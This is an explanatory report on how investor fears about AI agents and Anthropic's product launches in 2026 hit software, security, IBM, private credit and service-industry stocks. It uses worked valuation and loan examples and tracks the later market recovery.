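Many software companies charge per user, or "seat". Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI threatened this model because it lets businesses do more with fewer staff. Suppose a company pays $150 a month for each of 1,000 salespeople, or $1.8 million a year. If AI agents let it do the same work with 800 people, the bill drops to $1.44 million. To make up the lost revenue, the software company has to raise its price by 25% or find something else to charge for. Its own costs barely change, because it still has to write and run the program. If it had been earning a 20% profit margin on this customer, the $360,000 it loses equals its entire profit from them.

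Customers may also build their own programs now that AI has made code cheaper to write. Even a believable threat to leave may win them a discount when they renew their contracts. Legal technology firms face a similar risk because many of them sell products built on models such as Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) raised the possibility that their customers would save money by going directly to the AI developers.

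An agent can also come between the user and the program. A manager who asks Claude which customers are late in paying no longer needs to open the program that holds the records. The program still runs, but the manager now depends on Claude, and Anthropic can charge for that. The software company also becomes easier to replace, because fewer people are used to its screens. The consulting firm Deloitte expects large companies to run dozens of agents from different suppliers, according to Yicai's *软件股指数反弹、半导体回调* (2026). Deloitte thinks the valuable position will belong to whoever supplies the layer that assigns work to these agents and checks what each may do.

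Yicai also reports a July estimate from the research firm Gartner that up to $234 billion of yearly business software spending would be at risk from agents by 2030. That is about a fifth of what companies spend on software subscriptions, and Gartner expected the most direct effect on per-seat pricing. The industry as a whole could lose much less, because some of the money would probably move from one software company to another.

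### What slower growth does to a share price

None of this had reduced software companies' profits by February, but a share price depends mostly on later years. If a company's profit grows at a constant rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r, the sum of its discounted future profits simplifies to

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g).

The table shows the value of a hypothetical software company at different rates of long-term growth. The company expects to earn $100 million next year, and r is 10%.

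| Long-term growth | Value | Change from 4% growth | Profit in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,667 million | | $122 million |
| 3% | $1,429 million | −14% | $116 million |
| 2% | $1,250 million | −25% | $110 million |
| 0% | $1,000 million | −40% | $100 million |

Cutting a company's growth from 4% to 2% reduces its value by a quarter, even though next year's profit is the same. The year after, the company earns $102 million instead of $104 million, a gap that exchange rates could hide. Even in year 6, its profit is only 9% lower. So even if good results in 2026 showed that software companies were not collapsing, they could not show that investors were wrong to pay a quarter less.

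By this formula, the software fund's 22.6% fall equals the effect of cutting long-term growth from 4% to about 2.2%. Companies that investors expected to grow faster had more to lose, since a cut from 6% to 4% would reduce a company's value by a third. A higher discount rate could have had the same effect. If growth stays at 4% but investors want a 12% return, the company in the example is again worth $1,250 million. McMullan said investors had been paying extra for software companies' predictable revenue and that this premium was shrinking.

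### Security companies and IBM

On Friday 20 February Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which looks for security flaws in a company's code and suggests repairs. Ordinary scanners compare code with a list of known problems. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) said the tool instead traces how data moves through a program, as a human researcher would. The company's staff had used Claude to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software. Anthropic offered the tool as a limited preview, and developers had to approve every repair.

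Security shares fell that Friday, according to the Israeli technology news site CTech, and again on Monday, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*.

| | Main business | 20 February | 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | managing the parts that make up software | nearly −25% | |
| Okta | log-ins | −9.2% | about −6% |
| CrowdStrike | detecting attacks on computers | −8% | about −11% |
| Zscaler | secure network access | −5.5% | about −11% |

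Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* gives slightly smaller falls for Friday, such as 7.3% for CrowdStrike, because it measures from the opening price. A fund of cybersecurity shares fell to its lowest level since November 2023.

Forrester thought the fall in JFrog's shares made the most sense, because JFrog sells specialised controls over how software is put together and agents could take over that work. It saw less reason for the others to fall, since CrowdStrike does not analyse code and Okta does not repair it. SecurityWeek pointed out that GitHub had offered AI code repairs for years and that Google was making progress too. Madeline Brooks, an analyst at Bank of America, told clients she disagreed with the selling, according to Webull. Investors who sold CrowdStrike were probably reacting less to this tool than to what Anthropic might release next.

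Also on Monday, IBM fell 13.2%, its biggest daily drop since 18 October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). Anthropic had published a blog post about COBOL, an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. The drop left IBM down 27% for February, possibly its worst month since 1968 (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*), so the shares had already lost about 16% that month before the post was published.

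The post described a use for Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic already sold. Replacing COBOL had been slow and expensive mainly because few people still understood the old programs. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) said Claude Code could map how the parts of a program depend on each other, write the missing documentation and translate the code piece by piece, and that teams could finish "in quarters instead of years". Human engineers would still choose what to replace first and decide whether the tests were good enough.

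IBM replied that moving code could not reproduce decades of joint work on hardware and software, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. Brian Klingbeil of Ensono, which runs mainframes for other companies, argued that AI makes it easier to keep using mainframes. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is reasonable, since a bank that can understand its old programs has less need to abandon them.

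Morgan Stanley's experience supported Anthropic's side. CIO Dive reported that the bank had converted more than 17 million lines of COBOL and other old code into modern languages using an AI tool it built itself. The bank may still use mainframes, which can run modern languages too. But IBM also sells consulting, and Anthropic's post said such projects had once needed "armies of consultants", so IBM could lose some of that work even if it kept its mainframe customers.

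### The replies from Huang and the software companies

Huang called the fear "the most illogical thing in the world" at a conference on 4 February. According to Business Chief's *NVIDIA's CEO*, he reasoned that software is a tool, and that an AI system, like a person, would use existing tools instead of inventing new ones. He repeated the objection to CNBC after Nvidia's results on 25 February. Software shares had already risen that day, according to *Nvidia’s Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff* (Khan, 2026).

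Huang's argument is a good answer to the idea that agents will make software unnecessary. If he is right, agents may use more software than people do, because one employee can run many agents at once. But software companies may not get paid for that use. A company that charges per user for a customer database could lose revenue if its clients pay for fewer users, even if their agents use the database all day, unless it finds a way to charge for the agents' use.

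Owners of data have a stronger defence. Anyone can write instructions for reviewing a contract, but Thomson Reuters and RELX own legal databases built up over decades, and lawyers have to be able to rely on the cases cited. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) therefore saw no good reason to sell shares in the owners of legal data. Morningstar's report on Thomson Reuters found that the threat was greater for software that automates lawyers' routine work. That is still a serious problem for Thomson Reuters, because its legal division brings in about half its revenue and it had made this kind of software a major source of growth. Morgan Stanley analysts said most investors they had spoken to expected the company to struggle to keep up its growth in legal services.

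Anthropic later worked with several of the companies whose shares it had hurt. It released twelve more legal plug-ins and let users connect Claude to Thomson Reuters' legal assistant CoCounsel and to DocuSign, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic expands legal AI offerings with new Claude Cowork plugins*. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne built one of Anthropic's models into their security products, SecurityWeek reported.

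These partnerships suggest that Anthropic needed the other companies' data and customers, or at least found it cheaper to use them than to compete. It is unclear how the companies will divide the money. A lawyer who reaches CoCounsel through Claude still pays Thomson Reuters but works all day in Anthropic's product, which is what investors feared. The security companies are better placed, because their customers still buy the security product and the AI model is one part of it.

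Large companies also find it hard to switch software because their staff know the program, other systems depend on it, and auditors have approved its controls over who can see what. Desiree Motamedi, a marketing executive at Salesforce, said that a customer's existing permissions and controls carry over when Salesforce's software is connected to outside AI assistants. The difficulty of switching protects Salesforce from losing a customer altogether, but does much less to stop a customer from renewing for 800 people instead of 1,000.

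### Software shares after February

The software fund kept falling until April, then rose 41% by 13 October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). A rise of that size would reverse a 29% fall.

The recovery was uneven. 杨 reported in *软件股迈向二十年来最长连跌，AI扰动之忧再度来袭* that the fund fell for nine trading days in a row in June, losing more than 16%, and was heading for its longest losing run since 2006. Adobe lost 7.7% on the last of those days, after it announced that its finance chief would leave and published results that made analysts more worried about AI. Oracle lost 23% in the six days after its own results. Because Oracle is also a large builder of data centers, part of the June fall may have come from the doubt about spending. On 26 August Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, fell 12% on renewed fear of AI, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s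 *IGV Archives*.

Emily Herbert of the Financial Times (2026) reported that by late November, shares in the S&P 500's software companies were together only slightly below where they had started the year. The performance of individual companies' shares varied enormously.

| | Change in share price, January to late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | +72% |
| Salesforce | down more than 30% |
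| Adobe | down more than 30% |
| Intuit | −58% |

Investors who sold security shares in February because of Claude Code Security made an expensive mistake, as the shares later rose. Herbert attributes the rise to the growing risk of AI-driven break-ins and data leaks, which CrowdStrike and Palo Alto sell protection against. AI turned out to help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic had warned in its February announcement that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses faster than ever.

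Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit did not recover, so the average recovery in software shares is weak evidence that the fear of disruption was wrong. Some of that recovery may have had nothing to do with software. Brian Levitt of the fund manager Invesco told Yicai in August that software shares had done better than chip shares because those had become too expensive, and that software companies had not solved their problems. Herbert's sources were more optimistic, saying investors now believed that companies with many customers and their own data were fairly safe. Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group told Herbert that investors still did not know who would win or lose from AI, which seems fair given how often they changed their minds that year.

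### Salesforce's autumn results

Salesforce charges mainly per seat, so its results are a useful test of the per-user argument. On 2 December it reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to October, up 13% and above the consensus estimate of $11.47 billion. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that the shares still fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. The midpoint of the company's revenue guidance for the next quarter was about 1% below analysts' forecasts.

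Part of the 13% growth came from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce acquired in November 2025. It contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, revenue grew between 8% and 9%. The guidance was for growth of 8% to 10%, and by then both years' figures will include most of Informatica's revenue. The underlying business therefore seems to be growing at about the same rate as before, and the apparent slowdown from 13% comes mostly from the acquisition dropping out of the comparison.

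Salesforce's operating profit rose about 21%, judging by the margins Xinhua gives, but its net income fell 2.5% and its free cash flow fell 33%. Profit per share rose 13% only because buybacks had reduced the number of shares by about 14%.

Customers clearly had not cancelled seats in large numbers. But many business software contracts last more than a year, so a customer that cut its staff in the spring may not have reached its renewal date. Signed contracts give some idea of future revenue. Salesforce's contracted revenue due within a year was $33.6 billion, up 14%, and its total for all years was $65.3 billion, up 10%, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). That leaves $31.7 billion due in later years, up only about 6%.

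Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told analysts that seats were "durable" and that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every type. Longer contracts should have made revenue due in later years grow faster than revenue due in the first. The slower growth gives his claim little support, though it doesn't disprove it, since these figures depend on when large customers renew. Salesforce also expected revenue due within a year to grow 9% in the next quarter, when analysts had hoped for 11%.

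Salesforce is responding to the loss of seats by selling its own agents, under the name Agentforce. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Agentforce was bringing in about $1.5 billion a year by the summer. That is about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the year, so a 4% drop in its other revenue would more than cancel it. In December Salesforce left out the revenue figure and reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks, up from 4 billion the quarter before. The number of tasks shows that customers use the product, but companies normally publish sales figures they are pleased with, so the omission suggests that Agentforce's sales were disappointing.

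Salesforce also released a plug-in that lets staff update their sales records by talking to ChatGPT. It had already made similar connections to Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and presumably decided that customers would use these assistants anyway. It is also spending heavily on automation, with deals worth almost $12 billion for three companies, two of which automate customer service.

### What agents could write by the end of 2026

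Two large projects later in the year support Anthropic's claim about old code, which looked bold in February. Jarred Sumner described the first in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic had bought it in December 2025. It consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the Zig programming language. Sumner moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

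GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The two timescales match Anthropic's phrase about quarters instead of years.

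In both projects, the owners rewrote a program they knew well and could check the new version against the old one. A bank with a COBOL system can make the same comparison, but may have nobody left who knows why the old program works as it does. A company that wants to replace Salesforce cannot see the original code.

Even so, the customer with 1,000 salespeople in the earlier example pays $1.8 million a year for its licences, 15 times GitHub's AI bill. But it would also have to pay engineers to build the replacement, then keep it secure and satisfy the auditors every year, so most companies will probably go on buying software. A new software company could spread those costs over thousands of customers and charge each of them less than Salesforce does. Cheap code may therefore hurt the established sellers more through new competitors than through customers who build their own software.

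## Private lenders with loans to software companies

Private equity firms own many software companies, so the public cannot trade shares in them. These firms buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and hope to sell them at a profit a few years later. Much of the borrowed money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. In February 2026 investors began to fear that AI would leave some of the software companies unable to repay their loans.

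### The funds and their investors

A private credit fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and individuals and lends it to companies, mostly at interest rates that move with the central bank's. The loans rarely trade, so the fund's managers have to estimate their value. Business development companies, or BDCs, are American funds of this kind that publish their holdings every quarter.

Some BDCs are listed on a stock exchange, where investors can sell their shares at any time but may get less than the stated value of the loans behind them. Investors in an unlisted BDC have to ask the fund to buy their shares back, and most of these funds buy back no more than 5% of their shares a quarter. The limit protects the remaining investors, because a fund that repaid everyone at once would have to sell its loans cheaply.

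### How much software companies owe

Estimates of software's share of these loans vary by a factor of two. Two of the figures below come from *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. Another comes from InvestmentNews' *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (2026). The highest comes from Fischer's *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*, which covers 175 business development company (BDC) portfolios.

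| Source | Loans counted | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | BDC loans, 2025 | over 15% |
| BIS | all direct loans, end of 2025 | 19%, or over $500 billion |
| InvestmentNews | many large funds, August 2026 | 20% or more |
| Fischer | BDC investments, March 2026 | about 32% |

BIS counted only companies that rent out software by subscription, a narrower category than Fischer's. Lenders' labels also affect the count, because a lender can file a company that makes hospital software under healthcare. *Software is in Trouble*, by the newsletter writer highyieldharry, reports that Bloomberg found 250 investments at seven large BDCs, worth over $9 billion, that probably belonged under software. The rating agency KBRA (2026) avoids these labels by reading the financial statements and credit agreements of more than 2,400 borrowers. Fischer's figure, which Octus built from individual holdings,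 is probably closer to what BDCs stand to lose if AI harms software of every kind.

### When a lender starts to lose

Suppose a private equity firm bought a software company in 2021 for $1 billion, paying $480 million itself and borrowing $520 million. Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* gives 48% as the average share that owners paid at that year's peak. If the company is sold, the lender is repaid first and the owners get whatever is left.

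| Value of the company | Change | Left for the owners | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | | $480 million | none |
| $700 million | −30% | $180 million | none |
| $520 million | −48% | nothing | none |
| $500 million | −50% | nothing | $20 million (4%) |
| $350 million | −65% | nothing | $170 million (33%) |

If the company's value halves, the owners lose everything and the lender loses 4% of its loan. Software shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to BIS. A fall of that size would leave the lender fully covered, but with much less protection against further falls. However, a company bought at the high prices of 2021 may have lost value well before the AI fears began.

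The lender can also wait, because a fall in the company's value costs it nothing while the company keeps paying. But when the loan falls due, a new lender who also wanted to lend 52% of the company's value would offer only $260 million. The owners would have to find the other $260 million for a company in which their stake is worthless, or persuade the old lender to extend the loan.

Interest can cause trouble sooner. Suppose the company earns $65 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. Annual interest on the loan was $31 million at 6%, a plausible rate when the central bank's was near zero, and is $52 million at 10%, with the central bank's rate near 4%. If competition from AI then cut the company's earnings by a quarter, to $49 million, they would no longer cover the interest.

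The lender might agree to add unpaid interest to the loan, an arrangement called payment in kind, or PIK. Two years of this at 10% would raise the debt from $520 million to $629 million, and a fall of only 37% from the purchase price would then leave the company worth less than its debt. The fund records the unpaid interest as income but receives no cash from it to pay investors who want to leave.

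### Blue Owl's loan sale

Shares in firms that manage private credit funds, including Blue Owl, Ares and KKR, fell along with software shares in February. The Bank for International Settlements found that listed business development companies (BDCs) lost about 10% on average between October and February, and that those with many software loans fell about five percentage points more than those with few. The gap suggests that investors were worried partly about software, but BDCs with few software loans fell too.

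On 18 February Blue Owl (2026) announced that three of its BDCs were selling $1.4 billion of loans to four North American pension and insurance investors at 99.7% of face value. Blue Owl Capital Corporation II (OBDC II), an unlisted fund for individual investors, was selling $600 million of these loans, about 34% of its commitments.

OBDC II also replaced its quarterly buybacks with payments to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The first payment, of up to 30% of the fund's net asset value (its assets minus its debts), was due by the end of March. Later payments would depend on earnings, loan repayments and further sales. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026) reported that Blue Owl had previously planned to resume withdrawals that quarter.

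An investor with $10,000 in OBDC II would therefore get up to $3,000 within weeks, but could no longer ask for the other $7,000 and had no promised date for receiving it. Under the old 5% limit, the same investor would have received $500 in the first quarter if everybody had wanted to leave. The change also removed any advantage in asking before others did.

The price is good evidence that large investors thought these loans were sound. It is weaker evidence about the loans Blue Owl kept, because the company chose which loans to sell and only 13% of those sold were in its largest category, internet software and services. Blue Owl's technology fund sold just 6% of its commitments. Craig Packer, the firm's co-president, later told investors that the buyers had received no guarantees or hidden incentives, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Tells Investors Its Loan Sale Had No Hidden Incentives*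 (2026).

Two days after the announcement, Cox Capital Partners and Saba, the investor Boaz Weinstein's firm, offered to buy shares in Blue Owl's funds at 20% to 35% below their stated value, according to Bloomberg's *Boaz Weinstein’s Saba, Cox Launch Tender Offer for Blue Owl BDCs* (2026). OBDC II's investors sold the two firms less than 1% of the fund's shares, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl BDC Investors Rebuff Boaz Weinstein’s Buyout Offer* (2026). Most holders evidently preferred to wait, though some may have ignored the offer.

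### The default scenarios

On 2 February, the day before the worst of the software selling, UBS strategists estimated that an "aggressive" disruption of American borrowers by AI could cause up to 13% of private credit to default, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026). In the same scenario, they estimated defaults of 8% for leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies that banks sell on to many investors) and 4% for high-yield bonds. Later that month UBS raised its worst case for private credit to 15%. Swissinfo's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* reports that UBS estimated the default rate at the time to be between 3% and 5% and feared that a shock to one industry would set off defaults in others.

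In March, Morgan Stanley forecast a lower default rate, but one it actually expected. It said the rate would climb to 8% because software borrowers had the most debt relative to profit and the least profit relative to interest, and many of their loans would soon fall due. It also said AI had not yet done material harm to borrowers, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026).

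To show how severe these scenarios are, the table gives a rough estimate of the share of software loans that would have to default to produce each total, assuming that 4% of all other loans default.

| Scenario | Total defaults | If software is 19% of loans | If software is 32% of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, March | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| UBS, 2 February | 13% | 51% | 32% |
| UBS, late February | 15% | 62% | 38% |

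UBS's 15% would therefore require more than a third of software loans, and perhaps most of them, to fail, unless the trouble spread to other industries, as UBS feared it might. Failures on that scale are possible, but they would mean the software industry had collapsed, which is much worse than slower growth.

Lenders can also recover part of a loan that defaults. If 15% of loans defaulted and lenders recovered 60% of the money in those loans, they would lose 6% of everything they had lent. UBS's wealth managers expected direct lending to return about that much in a year, according to UBS's *Should investors worry about private credit?* (2026).

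### The lenders' reply

Lenders answered that their loans are senior, meaning they are repaid before other debts and before the owners. Their trade body, AIMA, cites figures from the investment firm Aksia showing that loans with the first claim on a borrower's assets lost 0.8% of principal in total between 2013 and 2025. The rating agency Fitch knew the outcomes of eight defaults, according to GlobeSt (2026). Six ended in full repayment, and estimated recoveries in the other two were 70% to 90%.

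These records are reassuring about ordinary defaults, but eight cases are very few, and no lender between 2013 and 2025 had to sell many software companies while buyers doubted the whole industry. A software company has few buildings or machines to sell, so the amount a lender can recover depends mainly on the company's expected future earnings.

Houlihan Lokey (2026), an investment bank that values private loans, found that more than two-thirds of borrowers had increased both revenue and profit in the second quarter of 2026. In March, KBRA (2026) judged the risk from AI to be manageable, with a modest rise in defaults, because most software borrowers had time to adapt. Although current profits are a good guide to whether borrowers can pay this year's interest, they don't reliably predict what a new lender will offer in 2028.

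Fischer found that BDCs had marked down their software loans by less than comparable traded loans had fallen in price. The private loans may be safer, or managers may have been slow to admit losses. The same managers had marked down their shares in software companies more sharply, which could be an early sign of losses on the loans.

### Defaults since February

Fitch's default rate for private credit reached a record 6.3% in the year to August 2026 (Noto, 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). Software had the lowest rate of any major industry.

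| Industry | Default rate, year to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 9.9% |
| Industrials | 9.9% |
| Consumer products | 8.7% |
| All borrowers | 6.3% |
| Software | 0.6% |

The default rate for software companies had been 2.0% a year earlier and 7.5% in January 2025, according to Funds Society. The predicted wave of software defaults has not come so far. But Fitch follows about 1,300 borrowers in all, so 0.6% of the software companies is probably only one or two of them, and the rate could easily double in a month.

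Lenders have also been giving software companies more time to repay. Vukelj (2026) reported in *Private Credit* that most private software deals in 2026 were refinancings and extensions by existing lenders, and that new lenders were hard to attract. Software's share of new direct lending to companies owned by private equity fell from 22% in 2025 to 15%. The security software company Proofpoint extended $4.3 billion of loans that are traded among investors, but its interest margin rose from 3 to about 4.5 percentage points, according to Chronograph. According to Fischer, 35% of software companies' debt falls due in 2028 and 2029, so the hardest period for repaying or refinancing it is still ahead.

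Fitch's 6.3% default rate can mislead, because only 8% of the defaults were missed payments. Almost half over the year involved deferred interest or a switch to payment in kind (PIK). Noto (2026), in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*, reports that Houlihan Lokey's measure of defaults was only 1.5% of principal in the third quarter, up from 0.8% in the second. About 98% of that increase came from breaches of covenants (the financial conditions attached to a loan), which lenders often waive.

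### Strains that began before the AI fear

Much of the damage came from higher interest rates. According to UBS, about half of the loans that borrowers stopped paying normally in 2025 were made in 2021 and 2022, before or during the first rate rises. In the example above, the rise in rates costs the company $21 million a year, about a third of its profit, even if it loses no customers to AI. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 for the first time since 2023.

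Cindy Ma of Houlihan Lokey told Noto that healthcare borrowers had mostly kept growing, but had borrowed to buy other companies, and their debt had grown faster than their earnings. InvestmentNews also found troubled loans among businesses exposed to oil prices. Fitch's Lyle Margolis blamed uncertainty about interest rates and inflation, which kept private equity firms from selling struggling companies before their loans fell due, according to 杨 in *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*.

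Some software borrowers were also in trouble months before Claude Cowork appeared. MSCI's *Stress in Private Credit Is Broader than Tech* (2026) found that funds valued 6.1% of their technology loans below 80 cents on the dollar in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share in five years. The share of business development company (BDC) loans with payment-in-kind (PIK) interest also rose, from 5.4% in early 2022 to about 9.8% in late 2025, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Boston research cited by InvestmentNews. It then stayed level in the quarter of the software selling, and Fischer found that it fell among software loans.

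### Withdrawals and the regulators

Fear of AI had a clearer effect on investors than on borrowers. By April, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited withdrawals from private credit funds, The New Arab reported. Withdrawal requests at the ten largest unlisted business development companies averaged 13% of assets in the first quarter and 14% in the second, according to InvestmentNews. Fitch's averages, for a different group of funds, were 9.7% and 10.3%.

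A fund with a 5% limit that receives requests for 14% pays about 36 cents for each dollar requested. Investors who expect this may ask for more than they want, and those who were refused in one quarter may ask again in the next, so the figures probably overstate how many want to leave. The limits have not restored confidence. According to a September commentary in Yicai, listed BDCs' shares traded at about 25% below the stated value of their assets. OBDC II's investors had refused a discount in the same range in the spring.

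Large institutions kept investing. Private credit funds raised $190 billion in the first half of 2026, 53% more than a year earlier. This new money helps the managers, but not necessarily an older fund that individuals are trying to leave. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026) describes conditions like a bank run in such funds, with heavy withdrawal requests, too few new investors and loans that the funds cannot sell quickly.

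In April the International Monetary Fund expected the effect on the wider financial system to be contained, because only funds that offer regular withdrawals had this mismatch, but it warned that further defaults could spread concern to corporate debt in general (IMF). By October it was advising governments to limit borrowing and such mismatches in private credit (耿 and 刘, 2026, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*). The IMF also named a fall in AI investment and profits as one of the three main risks to financial stability. Private lenders could therefore suffer if AI takes customers from their software borrowers, or if AI disappoints and credit becomes scarce for everyone.

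## Insurance brokers, wealth managers, property firms and truckers

Software companies and their lenders were natural targets for fears of AI disruption, because AI can write software. In the week of 9 to 13 February 2026, investors also sold shares in four industries that have little to do with software. By Wednesday's close, Bloomberg was calling the selling the "AI scare trade" (Freund and Bonilla Ramos, *Real estate services stocks sink in latest 'AI scare trade'*). Two days later, Reuters' *From software to real estate, U.S. sectors under the grip of AI* (2026) used the same name for the selling of software companies, private lenders, data firms, legal publishers, insurers and property brokers.

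The table gives falls at the close of trading. Most come from CNN's Towfighi, in *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*. The wealth managers' figures come from iTiger's *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*; Towfighi gives the Raymond James and LPL figures the other way round. CBRE's dollar loss is worked out below. The other dollar losses are estimates from Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, DWealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) and Bakshi (2026), in *What's Going On With Algorhythm Stock Tuesday?*.

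| | Day | Falls | Market value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance brokers | 9 February | Willis Towers Watson −12%, Gallagher −9.9%, Aon −9.3%, Marsh −7.5% | over $20 billion |
| Wealth managers | 10 February | Raymond James −8.8%, LPL −8.3%, Charles Schwab −7.4%, Ameriprise −6.2% | over $20 billion |
| Property brokers | 11 and 12 February | Cushman & Wakefield −24%, CBRE −20%, Jones Lang LaSalle −19% | about $9 billion at CBRE alone |
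| Freight firms | 12 February | RXO −20.5%, Landstar −16%, C.H. Robinson −14.5% | about $17 billion |

These losses add up to at least $66 billion, about a quarter of what Nvidia lost on 26 February. They attracted attention mainly because their triggers were so small.

### An insurance app inside ChatGPT

On Monday 9 February the Spanish online insurer Tuio announced an app that works inside ChatGPT. A homeowner answers questions in conversation and gets an instant quote, according to Alpert's *The Latest AI Selloff*. Alpert wrote that the app would also sell the policy in the same conversation, but *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (Leader's Edge, 2026) reported that this feature was still to come.

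In *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, Hughes (2026) blamed a different app, from the American comparison site Insurify. It uses ChatGPT to compare car insurance prices based on details such as the vehicle and the driver's record. But Insurify had launched it on 3 February, so investors had already had four trading days to react, and Tuio's announcement fits the date better. In *AI Fear and Insurance Stocks*, Johnson (2026) attributed part of the fall to Anthropic's plug-ins, which might do some of the consulting work that brokers sell.

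The Tuio and Insurify apps serve households, so they don't compete directly with the companies that fell most, Willis Towers Watson, Aon and Marsh, which mainly arrange insurance for businesses. Willis Towers Watson still had its worst day since November 2008. Bob Jian Huang of Morgan Stanley thought AI could seriously disrupt term life, car and home insurance within five years but was unlikely to hurt larger commercial business, according to MarketWatch's *The Stock Market Is Reflecting Fears of an AI Apocalypse* (2026).

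But the household business is large enough to matter. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March that Bank of America estimated more than $15 billion of insurance commissions, presumably per year, were "low complexity" and at real risk from AI. If brokers keep 20% of commissions as profit and investors pay 15 times profit, those commissions are worth $45 billion to shareholders. The $20 billion fall would then be reasonable if the listed brokers earned all of these commissions and stood to lose 44% of them. Small agencies earn many of them, so the fall looks too big unless AI also threatens the brokers' commercial work.

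The brokers' shares did not recover that week. Judging by weekly figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence, Willis Towers Watson regained only about 1% from Monday's close to Thursday's, and Gallagher lost roughly another 9%. Most of the brokers' shares were still below their earlier highs on 24 March, according to Leader's Edge, although Fortune had written in early March that investors had shrugged off the scare.

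### Altruist's tax planner

Altruist is a private company that holds client assets for independent financial advisers and sells the advisers technology. On Tuesday morning it added tax planning to Hazel, its AI platform. The tool draws up a tax strategy from a client's documents, according to The Daily Upside's *Why Altruist’s New AI Tax Tool Spooked Investors*. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) reported that shares in Schwab, Raymond James and LPL all had their worst day since the previous April.

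Hazel is a tool for advisers and should cut their costs. The worry, as Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence explained in InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*, is that competition could take those savings away, lower fees in the long run and move clients between firms. Suppose an adviser charges a client $10,000 a year and spends $7,500 on serving them. If AI cuts that cost by $2,000, profit rises from $2,500 to $4,500. But rivals can buy the same tool, and if they cut their fees by $2,000, the adviser has to follow. Profit then returns to $2,500, the client gets all of the savings, and a firm that never bought the tool earns only $500.

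That could happen to wealth managers, but Altruist's announcement was hardly evidence that it would. DWealth News pointed out that separate tools such as FP Alpha had offered advisers similar results for years. Schwab had a more specific reason to worry because Altruist competes with it to hold assets for independent advisers, but one added feature was unlikely to change that competition much.

### Property brokers fall without a launch

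On Wednesday investors sold shares in CBRE, Jones Lang LaSalle and Cushman & Wakefield, which arrange leases and sales of commercial property and manage buildings. No product launch clearly explained the selling, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Jade Rahmani, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told clients that investors were looking critically at businesses that charge high fees and employ many people.

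AI could hurt these firms by doing some of their brokers' work. It could also reduce the number of office workers, and so the office space that tenants need. Bob Sulentic, CBRE's chief executive, accepted on Thursday's earnings call that AI could reduce demand for offices, though he described this as a long-term trend. CBRE's shares fell again that day. At their lowest they had lost 26% in two days, or roughly $12 billion, according to Bisnow's *AI Scare Trade Wipes Out Billions From Commercial Real Estate Stocks*. They closed down 20%, which works out at about $9 billion. The selling also spread to owners of office buildings.

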